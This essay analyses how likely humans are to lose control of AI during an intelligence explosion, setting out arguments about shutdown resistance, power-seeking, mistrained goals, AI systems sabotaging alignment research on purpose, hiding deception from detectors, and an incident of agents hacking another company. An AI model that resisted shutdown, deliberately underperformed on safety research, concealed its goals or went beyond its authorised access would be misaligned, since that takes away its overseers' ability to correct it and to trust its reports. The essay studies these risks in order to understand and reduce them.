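# The probability of losing control of an intelligence explosion

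## What controlling an intelligence explosion means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the work of improving AI and make years of progress within months or less. It could lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Humans might or might not keep control of the result, meaning a lasting ability to direct, correct or stop it. Published estimates of the chance that they would fail to keep control range from about 1% to above 90%.

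The estimates vary partly because people disagree about AI. They also vary because people use the same words for different events, and because only some of the estimates account for the chance that no explosion happens.

### Good's proviso

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In the best-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".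 The filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage usually leave out this condition.

Good's proviso is odd because he expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. Its advice would be useful only if it were honest, and a machine that gives honest advice about its own restraint is already fairly docile. People would therefore need some control over the machine before it could tell them how to secure control.

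Good had tried other answers earlier. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that an explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Three years later, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted the world to end up with a single machine under the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. (He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.)

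In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) turned the proviso into a distinction between controlled and uncontrolled explosions. They examined the evidence for three claims. The first is that there is a substantial chance people will create human-level AI before 2100. The second is that, if they do, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. The third is that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything humans value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. The first two claims include rough likelihoods. The third, as stated, does not, although their recommendations are meant to make a controlled explosion more likely.

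### How software could drive an explosion

Good's argument does not establish his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the machine existed. A machine that can design a better machine may need longer for each improvement than for the last, in which case progress fades.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the conditions under which AI progress would speed up. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. They concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas factories need time to produce better chips. As AI systems get better at research and development (R&D), they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better systems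 that enlarge it further. If expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems do, a single leading developer could already sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on the "returns to research effort", r = λ/β. In the model of Chan and colleagues, λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the quality of AI software, A, rises. Once AI systems do all the research, the supply of research labour is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is exactly 1, it stays constant. If r is above 1, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, as long as r stays above 1.

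Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

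That calculation is uncertain. Two of the three estimates of r have 90% intervals that extend below 1, one of them down to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from hardware. If so, r would be lower in an explosion driven by software alone. Other gaps bias the estimates downward. For example, most ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training run.

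Besides diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues consider three frictions. The first is limits on computing power and data. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited evidence available implies that software alone could not produce an explosion. The second is tasks that resist automation, which could hold up everything else, though theoretical work suggests that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome this. The third is waiting time, since a training run can take three months or more.

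Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. As one sign of this, they cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They do not forecast an explosion, but the mechanism for one fits the existing evidence and the gap seems to be closing. That is reason enough to ask what would happen to human control if the threshold were crossed.

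### Misalignment, loss of control, takeover and extinction

Definitions of "loss of control" differ so much that the choice of definition alone can change an estimate of its probability. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions and found no common one. The definition from RAND, a research institute, requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts as its standard, requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails technically counts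 under the loosest reading.

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events by severity. They distinguish deviation, which causes harm below the level of a national emergency; bounded loss of control, which is severe and hard but not impossible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent. A forecaster who counts deviations could reasonably report a probability near 100%. Another who counts only strict loss of control could report a few percent, even if both agree on how likely each kind of event is.

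For an intelligence explosion, loss of control is best defined strictly, as the state in which AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer correct or stop them. People often confuse this state with three related events.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intend. Chan and colleagues point out that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Developers who notice this can retrain the system, restrict it or switch it off. As long as they can do so, they control the system even though it is misaligned.

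An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems, instead of humans, decide what happens in the world. Control can also fail without a takeover. Chan and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and warn that more capable systems might form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure that are hard to contain. People might be unable to remove such a network but still run their own governments and armies.

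Human extinction is one possible result of a takeover. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for other outcomes even when nobody can ever regain control, ranging from dystopias to a world in which humanity survives but no longer matters.

These events do not necessarily lead from one to the next. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Passive loss can begin without any AI system having a hostile aim. Extinction does not require a loss of control, since people could use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen.

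Confusing loss of control with extinction matters most when people compare estimates. Suppose someone thinks that an AI takeover has a 50% chance of happening and that one takeover in five would kill everyone. She would put the chance of extinction from a takeover at 10%. That looks optimistic next to a colleague's 40% estimate for loss of control, even though she thinks losing control is more likely than the colleague does.

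An intelligence explosion could also end badly under human control if a small group used the AI systems it controlled to dominate everyone else. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges an explosion would bring. Chan and colleagues treat the erosion of checks on power as a danger distinct from loss of control, partly because automating the main functions of a state would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be ruler needs.

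*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control differently, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and holds that control is always relative to somebody. By that standard, the citizens of an AI-enabled autocracy have lost control and its rulers have not. That is a fair point, but losing control to AI systems and losing it to an autocrat who commands them call for different remedies, and one estimate cannot usefully cover both. A technique that made AI systems perfectly obedient would end the risk of losing control to them, but it would not stop an autocrat from using them.

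### Two uncertainties in one number

Because control might fail with or without an explosion, the total probability of losing it has two parts:

P(loss) = P(explosion) × P(loss given explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(loss given no explosion)

P(loss given explosion) is the conditional probability that humans lose control if an intelligence explosion happens. Some authors split it further into long chains of conditional steps, but the two-part version is enough to show how a headline figure can mislead.

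We can set the last term to zero for now, so that control can fail only in an explosion. Suppose Anna thinks an explosion is 80% likely and would have a 10% chance of ending in a loss of control. Ben thinks an explosion is 10% likely but would have an 80% chance of ending in a loss of control, so both put the overall probability of losing control at 8%.

If Anna could lower the chance of an explosion by ten percentage points, she would reduce the total risk from 8% to 7%. Lowering the probability of losing control if one happens by ten points would eliminate the risk. The effects are reversed for Ben, who would eliminate the risk with the first reduction and lower it to 7% with the second. Unless one of these reductions is far cheaper than the other, Anna should spend her money on making an explosion controllable and Ben should spend his on preventing one.

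Anna and Ben would also react differently to convincing evidence that an explosion had begun. Anna's estimate would rise from 8% to 10%, and she would carry on much as before. Ben's would rise from 8% to 80%. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments have indicators to detect the onset of an explosion and options to pause particular AI research workloads. Ben has strong reason to want both in place before an explosion begins.

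Anna's and Ben's totals are equal only because the last term was set to zero for convenience. But people could also lose control without an explosion. Barrett and colleagues describe accounts in which this happens over years, as societies come to depend on AI, and Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose varying degrees of control to systems far below superintelligence. If P(loss given no explosion) is a modest 5%, Anna's total rises by one percentage point, to 9%. Ben's rises by 4.5 percentage points, to 12.5%, because he thinks an explosion is unlikely.

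Suppose that Anna and Ben both become certain that an explosion will happen. The formula then reduces to the conditional probability, which they still put at 10% and 80%. Better measurements of r would not resolve this disagreement, because r governs how quickly AI software improves, not what the resulting systems pursue or whether anyone can correct them. Speed does affect the risk, but in more than one way. Chan and colleagues expect a faster explosion to leave less time for precautions, and they expect people who no longer do the research to lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. They also note that AI systems could speed up safety research. Judging how these effects balance requires evidence about control, rather than growth.

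Good changed his mind about whether people could control an intelligence explosion, but he did not retract his prediction of one. He had opened his 1966 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat later found among Good's papers, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He had come to think that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

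## Arguments about whether a superintelligence would resist control

Good's late pessimism rested on international competition, but other writers have argued that a superintelligence would escape control even without such competition, either because it would have reasons to resist or because nobody could check it well enough beforehand. Most of their arguments start from general facts about goals, training or computation, and few use measurements of real AI systems. Such arguments can show that a loss of control is possible, but estimating its probability also requires knowing how often the dangerous case would arise.

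### Shutdown, resources and almost any goal

A system whose only aim is to prove theorems has no interest in survival for its own sake. But it will prove nothing after someone switches it off, and it will prove more with more computers. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued along these lines in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. Philosophers call it instrumental convergence: very different final goals call for the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. As an argument about control, it runs like this:

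1. For almost any final goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains resources.
2. A sufficiently capable system does whatever best serves its final goal.
3. Humans can switch the system off, and they hold resources that it could use.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently capable system with almost any final goal will try to prevent its shutdown and take those resources.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent will not necessarily do something just because it would be useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice all the others to one of them. Even agents that do seek power may want only a little, just as most people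 want a salary but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts catastrophe must show that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them.

The objection works against the argument as stated, but Thorstad requires the argument to show more than a loss of control. A system might resist being shut down even if it wanted nothing else from humanity, just as people who would never rob a bank still fight for their lives. If it acted against human wishes and nobody could stop it, it would already be out of control.

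How common are goals that favour resistance? Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, approached this mathematically. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. They define the power that an agent has in a state s as

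POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state, which the agent can never leave, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

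Suppose an agent must end up permanently either switched off or in one of three rooms, and it cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 rooms, being switched off would get the highest reward in only one assignment in a hundred.

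Turner and colleagues prove general results of this kind. Under certain symmetry conditions, if one set of lasting outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then for any reward function, at least as many reshufflings of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them do not resemble the game's usual score. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

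The proven results cover optimal policies in finite environments, but real AI systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their surroundings. The results also assume that the reward function reasonably describes what a trained agent pursues. A later version of the paper states this assumption in a footnote and adds that it is roughly true for chess with a reward for winning but false in other cases. Developers use rewards to adjust a system during training, and the system may end up pursuing something other than reward.

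Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drops the assumption of optimality and extends the results to "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters. But its prediction about trained systems still holds only insofar as they optimise the reward function from their training. Turner now considers the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment.

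Thorstad doubts that the count would be very informative even about an agent that did optimise its reward. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If he added blackmail and murder to the list, most reshufflings of the numbers would favour some crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Developers do not choose rewards at random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that it may be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

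Thorstad also describes a case in which the same mathematics leads to a reassuring conclusion. The example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the agent does best by entering it under most reward functions. Developers could then make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland, which seems too easy. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see no important difference between one way of counting sheep and another. But then the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

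The theorem therefore gives a share of possible reward functions, not the chance that developers will build a system that resists them. To estimate that chance, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce. Instrumental convergence still gives us reason to expect resistance from a very capable system that has an ambitious goal and no strong reason to accept correction, but how likely such a system is depends on how developers train it.

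### Goals that training does not fix

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing advocates of halting work on superintelligence, think that training would almost certainly produce the wrong goals. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) can be put as follows:

1. Developers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well in training.
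2. Many different goals would lead to good performance in training, and they would come apart once the system had options that it lacked in training.
3. Hardly any of those goals, pursued with superhuman ability, would leave room for what people value.
4. A superintelligence with any of the others would want resources that people need, and would be able to take them.
5. Nobody could repair the mistake afterwards.
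6. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die.

Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had many surviving children, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and those people invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. AI researchers have seen simpler failures of the same kind. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

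In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would win, but they do not predict how. They compare the situation to a game against the chess program Stockfish, in which a human player can foresee the result but not the program's moves.

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already argued for nearly the opposite view in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023), which compares controlling an AI with raising a child. Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, through example, reward and punishment, yet most people absorb the values of their culture fairly well. The essay argues that developers have more control over an AI, because they can read and change every weight in a network, reset a model's memory, and repeat an experiment exactly, in as many simulated environments as they like. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like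 AI, quotes the essay at length in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to remove hidden motives. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that improves performance. If part of a network were secretly planning to kill its developers, gradient descent would tend to repurpose that part, because it could be helping with the task instead.

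The argument that gradient descent would remove plots is strong when the plots take up capacity and contribute nothing, but weaker when the motive helps the system do well. If a system behaves well because it expects good behaviour to keep it running until it can escape, that motive contributes to its score. Gradient descent then creates no pressure to remove it unless some other motive would achieve the same score using less capacity.

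Byrnes also objects that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, so the argument fails for at least one kind of learning system. He expects the most powerful AI to be more like that kind of system than like today's language models. Such an AI would also keep learning as it worked, so even after thousands of tests, developers would be using a system slightly different from the one they had tested. Byrnes attributes children's sociability more to evolution than to parents, and points out that nobody knows how to reproduce the inborn drives behind it. Belrose replied in the comments on his post that the case for control applies to nearly any system whose weights developers can optimise directly, not only to language models.

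Byrnes also points out that an easy method of control helps only if people use it. Some developers will want an AI that pursues a goal as relentlessly as an ambitious founder would, and others will think it wrong to build minds that can only obey. Both are reasons to expect someone to build an uncontrolled system, however good the available control techniques are.

In his reply, *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares distinguishes having a network's weights from understanding them. He agrees that researchers could probably work out what goes on inside AI systems eventually, and that this is a reason for hope, but the research has been slow. He also worries that AI systems may become capable enough to need controlling before researchers understand them well enough to control them.

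Belrose and Pope's later essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, challenges the claim that acceptable goals are rare. It responds to a related argument, that future AI systems may scheme against their developers because a schemer could have any of a huge variety of goals. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything useful. Of the functions that fit any given set of training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed. Networks usually succeed anyway, because training does not pick among the functions at random.

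This reply removes one simple argument Yudkowsky and Soares could give for "hardly any", but it does not show that training will produce the goal the developers intended. Networks do best on new cases that resemble their training data, and no training example would have reproduced the situation of a superintelligence able to overpower humanity. The evidence from ordinary machine learning therefore gives some reason for optimism about modest extensions of current systems, but less about very large ones.

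Thorstad makes a similar argument based on how well AI systems understand language. When programmers had to write a machine's goal as a formula, it was easy to imagine the machine taking an instruction literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, described a system that would give everyone tumours to speed up its search for a cancer cure. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would do this. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such systems understand what people mean, but not that a superintelligence would act accordingly, since a system with quite different goals would have every reason to give the same answer.

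*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. That criticism seems fair about their decisive claim. The book's examples of misbehaving chatbots show that developers do not fully determine what a model does, but developers have usually been able to retrain or withdraw those chatbots. If the fatal divergence appears only once a system can win, no earlier observation can directly test how likely it is.

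The claim that nobody gets a second attempt is more about how bad a failure would be than how likely it is. A skydiver cannot repack a parachute on the way down, but most parachutes open because people learned from earlier failures that did not kill everyone who might have learned from them. Belrose and Pope would say that developers are learning from today's models in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think those lessons will stop applying when a system first becomes able to overpower its developers, because every earlier test took place under different conditions. Their near-certainty is justified only if the lessons are almost worthless at that point. The analogy with evolution is not precise enough to show that, though it does show how training could go wrong without anyone noticing. Estimating a probability would require evidence on how far good behaviour in weaker systems carries over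 to stronger ones.

### Checking a system in advance

Developers might try to avoid the problem by checking everything a superintelligence was about to do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that no such check can be complete:

1. A superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run.
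2. To contain it with certainty, someone must be able to decide whether any such program would harm humans.
3. No procedure can decide this for every program and every input.
4. Therefore, nobody can contain a superintelligence with certainty.

The claim that no procedure can decide whether a program is harmful rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose that someone nevertheless had a program called Harm, which always gave the right answer about whether another program would harm humans. We could then use Harm to solve Turing's problem:

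1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first simulates T on I, in isolation so that T itself can do no damage. If the simulation ever ends, the new program does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T halts on I, and does no harm if T runs for ever.
4. Run Harm on the new program. Its answer reveals whether T halts.

Since this would work for every T and I, Harm would solve a problem that no program can solve. So Harm cannot exist.

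The argument is flawed because developers do not need a procedure that works for every program. It is easy to verify that a program that prints the number seven and stops is harmless, and engineers can design far more complicated software in ways that let them prove specific properties of it. A checker could also block every program it failed to certify. This would block many harmless programs too, which might be expensive, but Turing's theorem does not rule it out. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) goes further and disputes that standard results in computability theory make every such trait of an arbitrary machine undecidable.

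The proof also doesn't depend on the system being intelligent. It applies to any computer that can run arbitrary programs, including a laptop, and people control laptops well enough by limiting what the laptops can access and turning them off. The proof rules out a perfect guarantee of safety whether a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm or a 90% chance, so it gives no reason to change an estimate of the probability of losing control.

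Verifying that an AI system is safe is difficult because nobody knows how to write "does not harm humans" as a precise mathematical property, or how to prove such a property about a network with hundreds of billions of weights. These obstacles are much more relevant in practice than the halting problem, and better methods might overcome them.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that humans cannot fully control advanced AI by any method. He combines results on the limits of computation with arguments that people could not predict, understand or verify a sufficiently intelligent system. He also argues that it is up to those who build such systems to show that control is possible, and that nobody has.

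One of his arguments concerns a system that follows every explicit order. If the system is ordered to disobey, obeying requires it to disobey, and disobeying means it has failed to follow an order. This shows that no agent, including a soldier, can carry out every possible instruction, yet armies still function. An occasional nonsensical command need not prevent people from controlling a system, in the sense of being able to direct, correct or stop it.

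Yampolskiy illustrates different meanings of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under direct control might brake at once in the middle of a motorway. One that interpreted the order sensibly would look for a safe place first, and one that tried to serve the passenger's deeper interests might decide that stopping was a bad idea and drive on. The more the car relies on its own judgement, the better it can protect the passenger from foolish orders, but the less the passenger decides. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both complete safety and complete authority over a superintelligence.

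That seems right, and it matters for an intelligence explosion because humans could not review most decisions and would have to delegate them. But the existence of a trade-off does not show how badly people would have to fare under it. People accept imperfect control over companies, governments and aeroplanes. His argument about the burden of proof is a good reason to demand evidence of safety before building a superintelligence, but a lack of such evidence does not show that control would probably fail.

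### Passing goals on to a successor

Once AI systems design their own successors, instrumental convergence seems to imply that goals would pass down the line:

1. A system that designs its successor will choose the design that best serves its own goals.
2. A successor with different goals would usually serve them worse.
3. Therefore, each system will try to give its successor the goals that it has itself.

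If the early AI systems in an intelligence explosion were aligned, they would want aligned successors, and human control might survive many generations of systems. Misaligned systems would have a motive to pass on the wrong goals and hide what they were doing.

The argument has a gap, however, because an AI system that tries to align its successor might fail. If it uses today's training methods, it faces the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, even if its intentions are perfect. Small failures could add up. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a new dangerous goal. Over 20 generations, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If humans or other AI systems caught and repaired nine out of ten such errors, the figure would fall to about 4%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the generations are independent,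 which is doubtful when one system trains the next. But the example shows how the risk can depend on whether errors remain correctable along the way, as well as on whether the first system is aligned.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a formal version of the problem, in which a reasoner has to trust a stronger one. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, within a formal mathematical system T, that the action serves its goal. It must decide whether to approve a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. The agent cannot predict the successor's individual actions without finding all the successor's proofs itself. It can establish only that the successor will prove in T that each action serves the goal before taking it. To approve the successor, the agent therefore needs a general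 assurance that whatever T proves is true.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules out this assurance. Löb showed in 1955 that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. An agent whose formal system contained the assurance for every P could therefore prove every P, including the claim that a disastrous action is safe. The agent can consistently trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but that successor could trust only one that was weaker still. An intelligence explosion would need a long series of successors, and under this restriction each would have less reasoning power than the one before.

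Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of relying on proofs, and shows that it can come to trust its own future beliefs in a precise sense. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, but the result suggests that the difficulty comes partly from requiring certainty.

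Developers do not approve new AI systems by proving theorems about them, so Löb's result does not mean that control will fail. The practical difficulty is similar in one respect, because someone less capable must judge a more capable system by its behavior on tests they can devise and understand, then rely on it in situations they could not have devised or understood.

A misaligned system would also face the difficulty of ensuring that a more powerful successor shared its goals. If it could not be confident of this, it would have a reason not to build one, or to build one more slowly, which might delay an intelligence explosion. That reason would weaken if the system expected its developers to replace it anyway, because refusing to help would not protect its goals, while helping would give it some influence over the successor.

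## Arguments about whether safety research could keep pace

Developers are more likely to catch an alignment error before one AI system passes it on to the next if they have more time to look for it. An intelligence explosion would give them less time, but it would also supply AI labour for the search.

Suppose that, at today's pace, people would need five years to build an AI system able to take over and three years to learn how to make it safe. If AI labour made both kinds of research 20 times faster, the safety methods would still arrive first, in less than two months compared with three for the dangerous system. If AI labour made safety research only five times faster, the methods would take more than seven months and arrive over four months too late. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a fast explosion is most dangerous when safety research speeds up less than everything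 else. Work that people insist on doing themselves, such as reading results and deciding whether to continue, will not speed up much.

### Using AI to solve alignment

The blogger Scott Alexander makes the optimistic case in *My AI Opinions*, which he published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He starts from the least capable AI system that could solve the alignment problem. The argument has four steps:

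1. A million top human researchers, with centuries to work on it, could probably solve the alignment problem.
2. A developer could get as much work out of AI systems no smarter than those researchers by running millions of copies at high speed.
3. Such systems might arrive before any AI system that could take over.
4. If they do, developers can use them to make the more dangerous systems safe in time.

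Alexander calls the deadline in the third step the point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. An AI system might pass that point by becoming overwhelmingly capable, or because AI already ran so much of the government and economy that people could no longer agree to change course.

If the argument works, it weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case based on the crudeness of today's training methods. Developers would only have to use those methods to get honest, useful research out of systems about as clever as themselves, and those systems would invent the methods needed to align a superintelligence.

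A million automated researchers would help with safety only if the problem divides into pieces that they can work on separately, and if they can recognise the right answer when one of them finds it. Philosophers have disagreed about free will for more than two thousand years, and a million more of them might not have settled it. If the researchers were copies of a single AI system, they would also tend to share its blind spots.

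Alexander recognises that alignment research may be unusually hard for AI systems. Companies train them mostly on tasks with clear scores, plenty of data and commercial value, and the philosophical side of alignment is very unlike such tasks. AI systems might therefore learn to run an economy, or to overpower people, before they learn to do alignment research well. A system might also become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it while it was still unremarkable at other things.

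He replies that AI companies already train their systems to do machine-learning research, and some of that skill should carry over to alignment research. Some alignment work also has fairly objective measures of success. In interpretability, for example, researchers try to explain what happens inside a network, and they can check an explanation by testing whether it predicts what the network does. The reply is convincing for work of that kind, but less so for questions such as how an AI system should act in a situation nobody has foreseen, because no experiment can answer them.

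The other main objection is that a misaligned system might do the research badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The system would have a motive, since good alignment research would help its developers replace its goals. It could propose a slightly uninformative experiment or overlook a flaw in a proof. These would look like ordinary mistakes in a field where human experts disagree about which projects are promising. Alexander adds that systems able to sandbag undetected might arrive before systems able to solve alignment.

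He answers that a misaligned system itself needs alignment research to pass its goals on to its successor. It would therefore have to do the research properly in secret while giving its developers convincing fakes, which is much harder than just failing at the research. Developers might catch it through scalable oversight, in which weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems, or with probes for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. They could also make AI systems compete with each other. A system that handed over the real research would ensure that some copies of itself survived, while one that refused would risk losing everything to a rival that accepted.

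This answer works best against a system with ambitious long-term plans and some influence over its successor. A system that only wanted to avoid being retrained next week could sandbag without doing any secret research, and would have far less to hide. The offer to informers also depends on the AI system believing that its developers would honor it.

In the future Alexander considers most likely, developers have AI alignment researchers as good as top humans by the early 2030s. They get steadily better at detecting deception without ever fully understanding the networks. They also train systems against the detectors, which sometimes removes the deception and sometimes teaches the systems to hide it. Detection eventually overcomes concealment. Alexander admits that the opposite could happen, and that he may be optimistic because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their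 flaws. He also expects a good alignment team to do much better if it has years to work than if its company rushes it, and an intelligence explosion would make rushing more tempting.

### Handing safety work over to AI systems

In Alexander's scenario, people end up trusting AI systems to finish alignment research. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines how people could do this. Under what he calls full deference, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. He thinks that doing this in a hurry would be extremely risky, and would much rather buy more time. But a company whose staff checked everything would fall behind rivals that did not, and people can no longer control AI systems they do not trust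 once those systems are capable enough.

Before the handover, developers can treat every AI system as a possible saboteur, restrict what it can do and inspect its work. After it they cannot, and if they have misjudged the systems they will probably not get another chance. Greenblatt therefore wants several things to be true at that moment:

- The systems are not scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing goals of their own.
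- They do good work on vague, philosophical problems even when no human can check the result.
- They have sound judgement about strategy, including when to hold back from building something more capable.
- They stay aligned while doing the equivalent of decades of human work, during which they will learn a great deal and reflect on their situation.
- They can do all this quickly enough to cope with rival AI projects and other dangers.

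AI systems that are imperfect but good enough to begin with will make their successors better aligned and wiser than they are, and those successors will do the same. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points from which this works a "Basin of Good Deference". Inside it, alignment errors would shrink with each generation. He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but does not know how hard it would be to get into, and nobody has yet had a system capable enough to try.

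Greenblatt recommends handing over to AI systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, rather than waiting for the most capable systems possible, because they are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee during training. Systems about as capable as top human experts might still run more than 30 times as fast as people. Waiting for systems that did the work 500 times as fast instead of 20 times would gain little, because people would need at least a few months to make the handover safe in either case. Once in charge, the first systems could decide whether to trust more capable ones.

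An AI system just capable enough to help with alignment research may still be dangerous. This research offers few examples to learn from, so it may require a system that learns from limited experience as efficiently as the best human experts. Greenblatt points out that if such a system could also learn from far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, it might quickly become superhuman at most things. The helper in Alexander's argument would then arrive at almost the same time as the system it was supposed to make safe.

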